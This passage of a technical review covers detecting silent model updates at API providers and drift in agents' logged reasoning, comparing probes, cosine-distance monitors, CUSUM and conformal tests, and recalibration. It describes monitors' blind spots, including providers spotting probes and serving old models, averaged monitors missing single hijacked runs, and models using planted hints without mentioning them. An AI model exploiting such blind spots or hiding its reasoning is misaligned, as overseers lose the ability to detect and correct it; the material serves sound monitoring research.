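Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare how well methods detect small changes to a model. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They applied it to five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Log-probability tracking had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' text comparison. AUROC measures how well a method's distances separate altered models from unaltered ones. The uncertainty ranges of the two best methods overlap, so they differ more clearly in cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending every prompt once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 for log-probability tracking, $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the text comparison.

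In a later version of the benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached about 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's $2.20 covers a complete check of 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 a year for log-probability tracking covers only one request an hour. A complete set of new answers takes ten requests, and sending ten an hour would raise the price of log-probability tracking to about $1.40, closer to that of B3IT.

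| Method | Access needed | Requests per check | Published cost | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | About 250 | Under $1 per audit | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10 | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | One step of fine-tuning, or removal of 0.1% of weights |
| B3IT | Text and a low temperature | 15, after a search | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | One step of fine-tuning (AUROC 0.87) |
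| Relay test | Text and trusted reference answers | 250 | $0.003–0.048 per audit | A swap within one model family |

The results in the last column use different standards of success, so they should not be read as a ranking. One research group designed both TinyChange and the two methods that do best on it. The models tested were also far smaller than most commercial ones.

All the methods in the first TinyChange study struggled to detect changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trainable numbers to the model. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary fine-tuning step did. Many such changes may be harmless, but small changes to the weights don't always have small effects on behaviour.

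### What happened on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending one request an hour for over four months in 2025. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if the distance between two successive 24-request windows was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers.

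| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 were probably duplicates, since they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

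Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, which most of the endpoints in the study served. Published weights therefore don't guarantee a stable service. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 years of combined tracking, or 0.27 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 years, or 1.08 per endpoint per year. A few companies account for most of the difference.

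The method flagged no change at OpenAI, but this is only modest evidence that OpenAI's models stayed the same. The strict rule would have missed many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory. It might also have missed a rollout spread over several days, because neighbouring windows would have differed only slightly.

Chauvin and colleagues later ran B3IT once a day on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One was independently confirmed by the hosting company Together AI, which announced in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two other changes, both to the same DeepSeek model at other hosts, may have been similar replacements. The confirmed case shows that the method works on a live service, but that change was large and announced, so it is weak evidence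 of how well B3IT detects small, silent ones.

### Which closed models customers can track

Log-probability tracking was never possible for much of the market. The method's field study covered ten providers, but not Anthropic or Google, so it could not have caught the faults that affected Claude in August 2025. Access can also change. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This ruled out one-token requests there, but not on OpenAI's own API.

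B3IT can test more closed models, though its coverage has some odd gaps. Before the live study, the researchers searched for border inputs using up to 5,000 prompts per endpoint.

| Model | Provider | Border inputs found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 59 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
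| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google AI Studio | 0 |

The two results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that near-ties depend on the serving system as well as the model. A separate search covered 131 endpoints that cost at most $0.50 per million tokens on average, and found at least one border input on 78% of them. That figure may not hold for more expensive models.

B3IT also doesn't work on models that reason before they answer if the API hides the reasoning, because the customer can't see the first token the model produced. For this reason, the researchers couldn't test two open-weight OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock. The relay test may be more practical for a recent closed model that always hides its reasoning, since it needs only the final answer. The manufacturer would store 1,000 answers per prompt now and compare later answers with them.

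### What an alert can tell a safeguard

A sensitive probe can pick up changes that don't affect the manufacturer's detector. One suspected change at Chutes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. An alert also doesn't identify the cause, so the team still has to check its detector. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method to trigger more thorough investigations of this kind. None of these studies measured whether a detector's false-positive rate or recall changed when a probe raised an alert.

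These tests can also miss harmful changes. Most fine-tuning affects a model's answers on many subjects, so a one-letter prompt has a fair chance of revealing it. But the prompt "x" would not reveal a revised safety filter that blocks requests about chemicals, even if the filter stopped the manufacturer from ordering cleaning products. A single short request would probably not trigger a backdoor or reproduce a fault like Claude Code's lost reasoning. First-token tests can also miss a change that only makes answers end sooner.

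Partial rollouts and routing faults are also hard to detect because they affect only some requests. Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025 began with about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If such a fault hit requests at random, a B3IT check of 15 requests would have only an 11% chance of including a misrouted one, and a single odd answer would rarely be enough to trigger an alarm. The relay test's 250 requests would include about two. At the fault's peak of 16%, the 15 requests would include two or three misrouted ones on average, which might still be too few to detect.

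In simulations, Miao, Huang and colleagues estimated what share of requests a relay sent to another model. With 250 requests and an even split, the typical error was about six percentage points, and it fell below two with 2,500 requests. The simulations assumed that every request was equally likely to go to the substitute. If a provider routes by customer, prompt length or time of day, the probes may always go to one version while the agents use another. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by sending probes from the same account and region as its agents and at the same hours, but short probes will still miss a fault on servers that handle long inputs.

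These tests can take days to confirm a change. The log-probability field study compared one day's answers with the next, and the B3IT study counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within about four days. A customer can use a quicker rule, but will get more false alarms or have to pay for more requests.

Finally, a provider could recognise the probes and answer them with the old model. Hourly requests for one token after the letter "x" are easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this trick would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Their argument is reasonable for a large company with many customers, but weaker for a relay that already sells one model under another's name. Border inputs are somewhat harder to list in advance because they differ between models,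 though a provider could still recognise their short, repetitive pattern.

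## Detecting drift from the agents' own activity

The manufacturer's log records the text, tool calls and timings from every purchase. A monitor can check these records for drift without sending extra requests, and they include the long sessions and unusual orders that a short probe would miss. The records can't show why behaviour has changed, so probes remain useful as a second signal.

### A reference vector for each agent

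Narayanan and Nagaraj designed the monitor in *Recursive Governance* for banks that use AI agents. It tracks the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts, because this can change while the agent's outputs look the same. A credit agent might still approve 73% of applications, for example, but for new reasons that an attacker could exploit. The method has four steps:

1. Collect a set of approved runs and use a frozen sentence encoder to turn each run's reasoning into a vector of length 1.
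2. Average the vectors and rescale the result to length 1. This is the agent's reference vector, g.
3. In live use, average the vectors of the 100 most recent runs to get p.
4. Measure the cosine distance between the two:

D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

Agents fall into three tiers according to how much harm they could do. An agent's reference set needs at least 500 runs for the top tier, 200 for the middle and 50 for the bottom. It has to cover the agent's usual tasks and edge cases. The runs must not vary too much, and people must approve the reasoning in at least 10% of them.

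A distance between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold raises a soft flag, and the agent keeps working while someone reads a sample of its recent reasoning. A distance above 1.5 times the threshold raises a hard flag, which takes the agent out of service. A soft flag also takes the agent out of service if nobody resolves it within two days for a top-tier agent or 14 days for a bottom-tier one.

A hard flag also blocks every agent that depends on the flagged one, directly or through others. If the manufacturer's researcher were out of service, the executor would have to stop too, because its orders rely on the researcher's prices. Blocking dependent agents is a sensible way to contain a fault in one agent, but it would help less after a silent update, which changes all three agents at once.

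The monitor averages 100 runs, so it can detect a change in an agent's general habits but not a single attack. With vectors like those in the paper's simulation, one hijacked run with completely unrelated reasoning would add well under 0.001 to the distance, and the top-tier threshold is about 0.02. To catch a single attack, the manufacturer would still need a detector that scores each run.

### Matching the two sample sizes

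Even an unchanged agent has a distance above zero, because the averages of two samples of its runs differ by chance, and the threshold has to allow for this. Narayanan and Nagaraj aim for a false-alarm rate of 5% of checks for top-tier agents, 1% for the middle tier and 10% for the bottom tier.

The distance that chance alone produces between the reference runs and the recent runs is proportional to 1/N_reference + 1/N_recent. Repeatedly splitting the reference runs into random halves and measuring the distance between the halves therefore gives the wrong normal range, because the halves differ in size from the two samples being compared.

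| Tier | Reference runs | Real comparison | Half-split comparison | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 500 | 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 | 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 | Much too low |
| Middle | 200 | 1/200 + 1/100 = 0.015 | 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.020 | Too high |
| Bottom | 50 | 1/50 + 1/100 = 0.030 | 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.080 | Much too high |

In the top tier, this mistake caused an unchanged agent to be flagged about 90% of the time instead of 5%. In the bottom tier, it set the threshold too high, at 0.126 instead of about 0.052, so one agent that should have received a hard flag got only a soft one.

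The 90% figure is partly due to the simulation's 128-dimensional vectors. The distance adds up small random differences in every dimension, so it stays close to its average, and raising that average by half pushes nearly every check over the threshold. A rough calculation gives an error rate of 94% if the differences are spread evenly over all the dimensions, but 27% if the reasoning varies in only ten. The error rate on real text could therefore be lower, though still far above 5%.

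The remedy is a matched bootstrap, which simulates the real comparison using only reference runs. For a top-tier agent, the software draws 500 runs at random from the reference set, allowing repeats, and averages them, then does the same with another 100. It repeats this 1,000 times and sets the threshold so that only 5% of the pairs of averages are farther apart.

This restores the intended false-alarm rate if live runs behave like independent draws from the reference set. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real traffic may not behave this way, because successive runs can resemble each other and ordinary work can change slowly. Even a correct 5% threshold would give an unchanged top-tier agent a soft flag about every two months, because at 1,000 purchases a month each agent completes ten separate windows of 100 runs.

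### A simulation with large changes

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their system on 17 simulated agents. They made one top-tier agent fail, and the rules blocked the six agents that depended on it. They also added drift to the reasoning vectors of these seven agents. All seven got hard flags, while the other ten stayed within bounds.

The result confirms that the calculations work as intended, but it is weak evidence about real agents because the researchers generated the vectors from random numbers and ran no language model. They also made the drift easy to see, with distances of 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold for drifting agents and roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times for unchanged ones. A real update could easily produce distances between these ranges.

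The drift also spread from the failed agent along the chain of agents that depended on it. A silent update would make every agent on the changed model drift, wherever it was in the chain.

### A rule that needs to know the version

For a new version of the underlying model, *Recursive Governance* prescribes a strict sequence:

1. Suspend the agent immediately.
2. Discard its reference vector and the stored recent runs.
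3. Collect a new reference set and calculate a new threshold.
4. Let the agent resume only after it passes its full set of validation tests.

Top- and middle-tier agents get no exemptions. This rule is safe but takes a lot of work to follow. The manufacturer could not collect 500 live purchases from suspended agents, so it would have to replay old ones. That would take 4,000 model calls, and someone would have to read the reasoning in at least 50.

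The trigger is the weak point because it depends on the provider's API reporting a new model version. The system checks the API every hour for top-tier agents and every week for the bottom tier. But after a silent update, the API would still report the same version, and the agent would keep running with its old reference vector.

The distance could still reveal the change, but slowly. The manufacturer's agents handle about 33 purchases a day, so new runs would take three days to fill the window. The distance grows roughly with the square of the shift in the average, so when new runs fill half the window, the update has raised the distance by only about a quarter of the eventual increase.

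A small update might raise only a soft flag. The reviewer could then reasonably clear the agent because its reasoning looks sensible, leaving the outdated reference in place. A team could catch some of these updates by treating any unexplained soft flag as a possible model change and checking its probes before clearing the agent.

### Missing reasoning, misleading reasoning and the encoder

A provider can remove the text that the monitor reads. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) reports that one customer's stored Claude Code sessions contained all of the model's reasoning until 4 March 2026 and none from 12 March. Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that a new setting had hidden the reasoning without affecting how the model reasoned. A monitor that read the reasoning from those files would have lost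 its input within about a week. If it had embedded the remaining text instead, it would probably have raised a false alarm.

Customers could turn summaries of the reasoning back on. A monitor could use them, but a change in how Anthropic wrote the summaries might also look like drift.

Other parts of a log can partly replace missing text. In those sessions, each block of reasoning had a signature attached, and the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971. From the signatures, benvanik estimated that the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before the text disappeared. Cherny did not dispute the drop and named two changes to default settings that would have contributed to it. Counting characters is therefore a way to detect a change, but not to determine whether the reasoning got worse.

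A model's visible reasoning also does not always show why it acted. In an Anthropic experiment, models used hints planted in their prompts but often did not mention them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the problem is general enough that Narayanan and Nagaraj treat visible reasoning only as a proxy and recommend monitoring outputs as well.

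A sentence encoder may also respond to style as much as to substance. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) compared users' prompts with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. When the descriptions were general maxims, the AUROC on 100 synthetic prompts was only 0.51. Rewriting them as concrete first-person sentences, with no other change, raised it to 0.79. An update that altered only how a model phrases its reasoning might therefore move the average vector a long way.

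The encoder has to stay the same, because a new version would map the same text to a different vector and make every reference vector useless. If the manufacturer used a hosted encoder instead of a local one, it could check for changes by embedding a few saved texts again each day. The new vectors should match the old ones apart from rounding, whatever the agents are doing.

### Adding up evidence from run to run

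A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small signs of change that would not justify an alarm individually. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses one to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident, but the same rule works on a series of agent runs:

S_0 = 0

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + Z_i), where Z_i = log(f_1(x_i) / f_0(x_i))

Here x_i is the score of run i, f_0 is the distribution of scores before a change, and f_1 is the distribution expected afterwards. Z_i is positive when the score is more likely under f_1 than under f_0. The sum never falls below zero, so a long normal period can't build up a deficit that hides a later change. The test raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

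In the earlier example, harmless runs had scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an update raised all the scores by 1. For that change, Z_i is simply x_i − 0.5. A standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold h | Runs between false alarms | Delay if scores rise by 1 | Delay if scores rise by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 340 | 8 runs | 77 runs |
| 5 | About 940 | 10 runs | 140 runs |
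| 8 | About 19,000 | 16 runs | 740 runs |

Raising h from 4 to 8 doubles the delay in detecting the expected change but makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer. At 1,000 purchases a month, a false alarm would then occur about every 19 months, and the small rise would take around three weeks to detect. The team also needs a second sum to track falling scores, because they make a detector miss attacks without anyone noticing.

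These figures assume that runs are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this is hard to justify in deployed systems, where users and tools react to earlier answers and influence later ones. If each score had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the interval between false alarms at h = 8 would fall from 19,000 runs to about 100, by a rough calculation. A safer way to choose h is to replay long stretches of old logs in their original order.

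CUSUM also needs a guess about what scores will look like after the update. A conformal test martingale does not. It ranks each new score among the scores so far and turns the rank into a p-value, which is small when the score is unusually high. It then places an imaginary bet that small p-values will keep coming. One version starts with a wealth of M_0 = 1 and updates it as follows, with ε between 0 and 1:

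M_n = M_(n−1) × ε × p_n^(ε−1)

With ε at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 reduces it by about 30%. Two p-values of 0.01 at the start would raise the wealth to 25. If the alarm threshold is 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. *WATCH* (2025) explains that this guarantee follows from Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair bets, and requires that the order of the scores carry no information. The guarantee would also fail if the runs were correlated.

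A strong guarantee against false alarms can make a late change hard to detect. After 100 ordinary runs, the wealth in this example has typically shrunk to a few billionths, and the bets must recover all of that loss before the monitor can raise an alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a version that spreads its bets over many restarts. This makes it more sensitive to late changes while keeping the limit on false alarms. According to *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), runs made after the change also join the pool that the monitor uses for ranking, so the new behaviour gradually starts to look normal.

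Freezing the pool avoids this but creates a different problem when agents are supposed to learn. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that learned from one another as the correct answers to some questions changed. Alarm limits based on the agents' early behaviour repeatedly raised false alarms. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 rounds mostly avoided them. These moving limits caught an agent that turned malicious over ten rounds but largely missed one that did so gradually over 800.

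Helm and colleagues' method needs extra queries because it puts fixed questions to the agents, but the same dilemma affects monitors that only read logs. An overnight update resembles the fast attack, so a moving baseline would probably catch it, but would then accept the new behaviour as normal even if nobody had investigated. It might never trigger an alarm for a rollout spread over weeks.

### Tests on real data

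Most research on agent logs is about whether an individual run went wrong. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) even uses "drift" to mean a single run leaving its expected path. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, divides the field into anomaly detection, failure diagnosis, and assessments of agents' performance and trustworthiness. It has no separate category for changes from one month's runs to the next.

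Wang's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.83 on real Claude Code sessions, but it scores users' requests rather than agents' actions, so a silent update would not change the scores unless users began to write differently.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested monitors on the scores of four classifiers that judge whether text is harmful. One monitor compared the latest 100 scores with a frozen reference set and raised an alarm when their distributions differed too much. It caught 86.8% of the changes, after an average of about 40 prompts with that window size. The changes were artificial and large, with mostly harmful prompts replacing harmless ones. The classifiers stayed the same. On mixed traffic like that of a live service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

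A monitor may need new settings when the underlying model changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed CUSUM rules for conversations with GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules detected drift in only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, respectively, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. A design fault also prevented the CUSUM monitor from raising an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34.

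The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions is the closest to a test of drift detection on real agent logs from around the time of a service change. benvanik reported the figures, which come from an analysis that Claude itself produced.

| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
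| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

A monitor that counted tool calls could have detected a shift this large without reading any reasoning, but a stable baseline would have been hard to find. Reads per edit had already fallen from 21.8 to 5.2 between the weeks of 26 January and 9 February, before the supposed decline. The customer also went from running one to three sessions at a time to more than five, across ten projects, so the work changed along with the software.

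The audit examined past data after users had started to complain. Nobody had set a threshold in advance, so the audit gives no false-alarm rate or detection delay. Anthropic also had trouble recognising the problem, because its three changes affected different users at different times and together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

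## Recalibrating and retraining a safeguard after a change

A team that knows or suspects the model has changed can adjust a single number (such as a detection threshold), build a new detector, or do something in between. More thorough responses can repair more kinds of damage but need more data. If the team updates the safeguard using data from live runs, an attacker can influence what the safeguard learns.

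| Response | What changes | Data and labels | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | One number | A few hundred runs known to be harmless | Scores that have all risen or fallen together |
| New normalisation | The average and spread used to scale each feature | A few hundred runs known to be harmless | Features that have each shifted or stretched |
| Test-time adaptation | The detector's inputs | Unlabelled live data | New but harmless behaviour |
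| Full retraining | The detector itself | Often thousands of harmless runs, plus labelled attacks for some detectors | Changed patterns across many features |

### Setting a new threshold

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from the ranks of recent scores, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. Suppose the manufacturer collects n = 500 harmless runs on the new model and wants a false-positive rate of α = 5%. It scores the runs with the old detector, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and finds the position of the threshold by rounding up:

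k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ = ⌈0.95 × 501⌉ = 476

The detector then flags any run that scores above the 476th smallest score. The score of a new harmless run is equally likely to fall into any of the 501 gaps between and around the 500 old scores. Since 25 of those gaps lie above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 25/501, or 5.0%.

That figure is an average over all the sets of 500 runs that the manufacturer might have collected. The rate for one particular set follows a beta distribution, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. Here the distribution is Beta(25, 476), with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The manufacturer has roughly a 3% chance of getting a true rate above 7%.

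With 1,000 purchases a month, the number of runs affects the result as follows.

| Harmless runs | Time to collect | Average false-positive rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 days | 3.9% | 2.7 points |
| 200 | 6 days | 5.0% | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 15 days | 5.0% | 1.0 point |
| 2,000 | 2 months | 5.0% | 0.5 points |

The calculation assumes that all 500 runs are harmless and exchangeable with later harmless runs, meaning that their order carries no information. A gradual rollout would break the second assumption. Suppose an update raises all scores by one standard deviation, and half of the 500 runs come from before it. The new threshold would be too low, and the detector would flag about 9% of later harmless runs instead of 5%.

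Restoring the false-positive rate does not guarantee good recall. In the earlier example, harmless scores had a mean of 0, harmful scores had a mean of 2.5, and a threshold of 1.645 caught 80% of attacks. Suppose an update raises the harmless scores by 1 but leaves the harmful ones unchanged. With the old threshold, the detector would still catch 80% of attacks but would flag 26% of harmless runs. Raising the threshold to 2.645 brings the false-positive rate back to 5%, but recall drops to 44%. The calibration uses no attacks, so it cannot reveal this drop.

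### Adjusting the threshold after every run

Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold continually instead of once. Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for predictions given as a range that should contain the true value, for example, 90% of the time. The method widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success.

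For a detector, the equivalent of a miss is a false alarm. Let α be the target false-positive rate and α_t the rate that the detector currently uses to pick its threshold from the stored scores. After each harmless run, the update is:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the detector flagged the run and 0 if it did not, and γ controls the step size. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a false alarm lowers α_t by 0.475 percentage points, which raises the threshold. Each harmless run that passes without an alarm raises α_t by 0.025 points, so 19 such runs offset one false alarm.

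By a rough calculation that ignores random variation, this rule would lower the false-positive rate from 26% to about 9% within about 70 runs after an update that raised all scores by 1. Those runs would take about two days of purchases, compared with 15 days to collect 500 new runs. A larger γ would make the threshold adjust faster but fluctuate more.

The method needs no assumption about how the data change, but its guarantee covers only the long-run average. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the one ordinary conformal methods give for exchangeable data. A detector could meet a 5% average by raising no false alarms for months and a great many in one week. The guaranteed bound is also loose over short periods. With these settings, the average error after T runs is guaranteed to be within 191/T of the target, so the manufacturer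 would need 19,100 runs, or 19 months, to guarantee an average within one percentage point.

A bigger obstacle is that the rule requires feedback on whether each decision was right. Gibbs and Candès tested it on forecasts of how much share prices would move, where the true answer arrived the next day. They showed results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed method clearly failed on them. The adaptive method stayed close to its 90% target on all four.

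The manufacturer gets no such answer. To apply the rule properly, staff would have to investigate every alarm quickly and decide whether it was false. Controlling false alarms this way might be feasible, because staff could reasonably assume that most runs without an alarm were harmless. To control recall in the same way, they would need to know about the attacks the detector missed, which raise no alarm.

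### Rescaling the features

Moving the threshold cannot help much if an update raises some features and lowers others. Many detectors first normalise each feature by subtracting its average in the old runs and dividing by its standard deviation in those runs. The team can recompute both numbers from new runs and leave the rest of the detector unchanged.

Suppose messages from the old model averaged 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, while those from the new model average 600 with a standard deviation of 150. A 700-token message is three standard deviations above average by the old figures but only 0.67 by the new ones. From 500 independent runs, the team could estimate a feature's average to within about 4% of its standard deviation, so rescaling needs no more data than setting a new threshold does. The team should then set a new threshold too, because rescaling changes the scores.

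Rescaling might help with timing features, which varied most between models in Sanna's backdoor experiments, but Sanna did not test this. Rescaling cannot correct for a change in how features relate to each other. If long messages used to come with many tool calls and now come with few, the detector may still flag the combination as abnormal even when each feature has its usual average and spread.

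### Adapting a graph detector while it runs

Test-time adaptation adjusts a system to new data during use, without labels. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to detectors of abnormal nodes in a graph. In the paper's example, a detector trained on a graph of a shop's electronic products when it sold laptops and phones may flag drones as abnormal when they first appear.

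New kinds of harmless node look abnormal, and they make familiar nodes look abnormal too, because a graph network describes each node partly by using information from its neighbours. In one experiment, familiar nodes' scores rose more when more of their neighbours were new. Even familiar nodes with no new neighbours got higher scores, presumably because the effect had spread through several links.

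The method, called TUNE, leaves the detector unchanged and corrects its inputs:

1. A small network adds a correction to each node's features.
2. The detector's encoder describes each node twice, once with information from its neighbours and once without. A simple estimator fills in what familiar neighbours would normally have contributed to the second description.
3. A large gap between the two descriptions suggests that unfamiliar neighbours have distorted the first. Training adjusts the correction to make the gap smaller.
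4. The estimator learns from the nodes that look most clearly normal in both descriptions. The correction and the estimator take turns training.

Pan and colleagues tested TUNE with three detectors on eight datasets. They hid one group of normal nodes during training so that it would be new to the detectors at test time. TUNE raised AUROC in all 24 combinations. For one detector, AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.922 on Amazon data and from 0.504 to 0.632 on data from a question-and-answer site. GTrans, an older adaptation method, made that detector worse on all seven datasets where GTrans could run. Several scores stayed below 0.65 even after adaptation with TUNE, so some detectors still performed poorly despite improving.

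TUNE would be difficult to apply to the manufacturer's agents. It needs some nodes that still look normal to learn from, but a silent update could change all three agents at once. A gradual rollout would be closer to the conditions TUNE was tested in, because some agents would still use the old model. Even then, a graph of three agents has far less data than a graph of products or customers.

TUNE also relies on the new behaviour being harmless. It is designed to make unfamiliar nodes look more like familiar ones, so it might also make a new kind of attack look more familiar. The experiments introduced new kinds of normal node but no new kinds of attack, so they do not measure this risk.

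### Retraining in other monitored systems

A detector can learn new relationships between features through full retraining, but the data are often harder to obtain than the computing time. *LumiMAS*, for example, trains in minutes but would need about two months of the manufacturer's purchases as training data. The best evidence on when to retrain comes from computer operations and vehicles, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

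*Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining only when a drift test raised an alarm. It used 67 records of internet traffic from Yahoo and 17 records of server activity from the NAB benchmark. The schedule was weekly for the Yahoo data and daily for NAB. One of the detectors was an LSTM autoencoder, the same kind of network that *LumiMAS* uses.

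| F1 score of the LSTM autoencoder | Yahoo | NAB |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Retrained on schedule, recent data only | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Retrained after a drift alarm, recent data only | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Retrained on schedule, all data | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Retrained after a drift alarm, all data | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Scheduled retraining on recent data worked best. Retraining only after a drift alarm lost about half of the improvement on Yahoo but little of it on NAB. But retraining did not help every detector. The F1 score of a simpler method, based on the frequencies in the signal, fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on Yahoo when it used only recent data.

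The study is old, and its scores were low throughout. It tracked ordinary changes in traffic, not a sudden software update. The researchers also assumed they knew which training points were abnormal, and removed those points before training the autoencoder. A team that retrains on unchecked live runs doesn't know which runs to remove.

Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, where they tested a real software update. In their test system, four small vehicles parked themselves with the help of seven cloud services. A learned controller monitored processor and memory use and chose the most suitable of seven anomaly detectors for each service.

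The update included bug fixes, speed improvements and a change to how the system scheduled work. Processor use in the parking-spot service stayed between 22% and 52% before the update, but afterwards it often dropped to zero or rose to nearly 100%. Three drift tests measured this change.

| Drift test | What it looks for | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley | A lasting change in the average | 4.47 | 7.33 |
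| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | A change in the shape of a feature's distribution | 0.148 | 0.223 |
| Mahalanobis outlier rate | Unusual combinations of features | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The system raised a drift alarm only when all three tests agreed, which took about ten minutes. Requiring agreement should reduce false alarms, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov result was already just under its threshold of 0.15 before the update.

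The controller's F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.52 after the update. Retraining raised it to 0.65 on new data and kept it at 0.69 on old data. Each training batch contained 60% new data and 40% old data to keep the controller from losing what it had learned about the earlier system. Model-aware detection also trains on runs from several models. Retaining what was learned from old data could be useful if a provider reverses an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within days.

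Weiß and colleagues planted the faults themselves and used the known answers in place of an expert's judgement, whereas real staff would make mistakes and disagree with each other. The results also come from only one update to one application. The researchers deployed that update themselves, so they knew exactly when the system had changed.

### Agent defences that keep learning

Some agent defences learn from attacks instead of from normal behaviour. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a library of written security rules while the agent works. After each run, a language-model judge decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system turns the failure into a rule for what to check and how to respond. Before later tasks, the system finds the most relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions.

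With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the defence reduced the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDojo from 49.0% to 0.42%. It also reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that keeps revising its prompts, from 50% to 7.8%.

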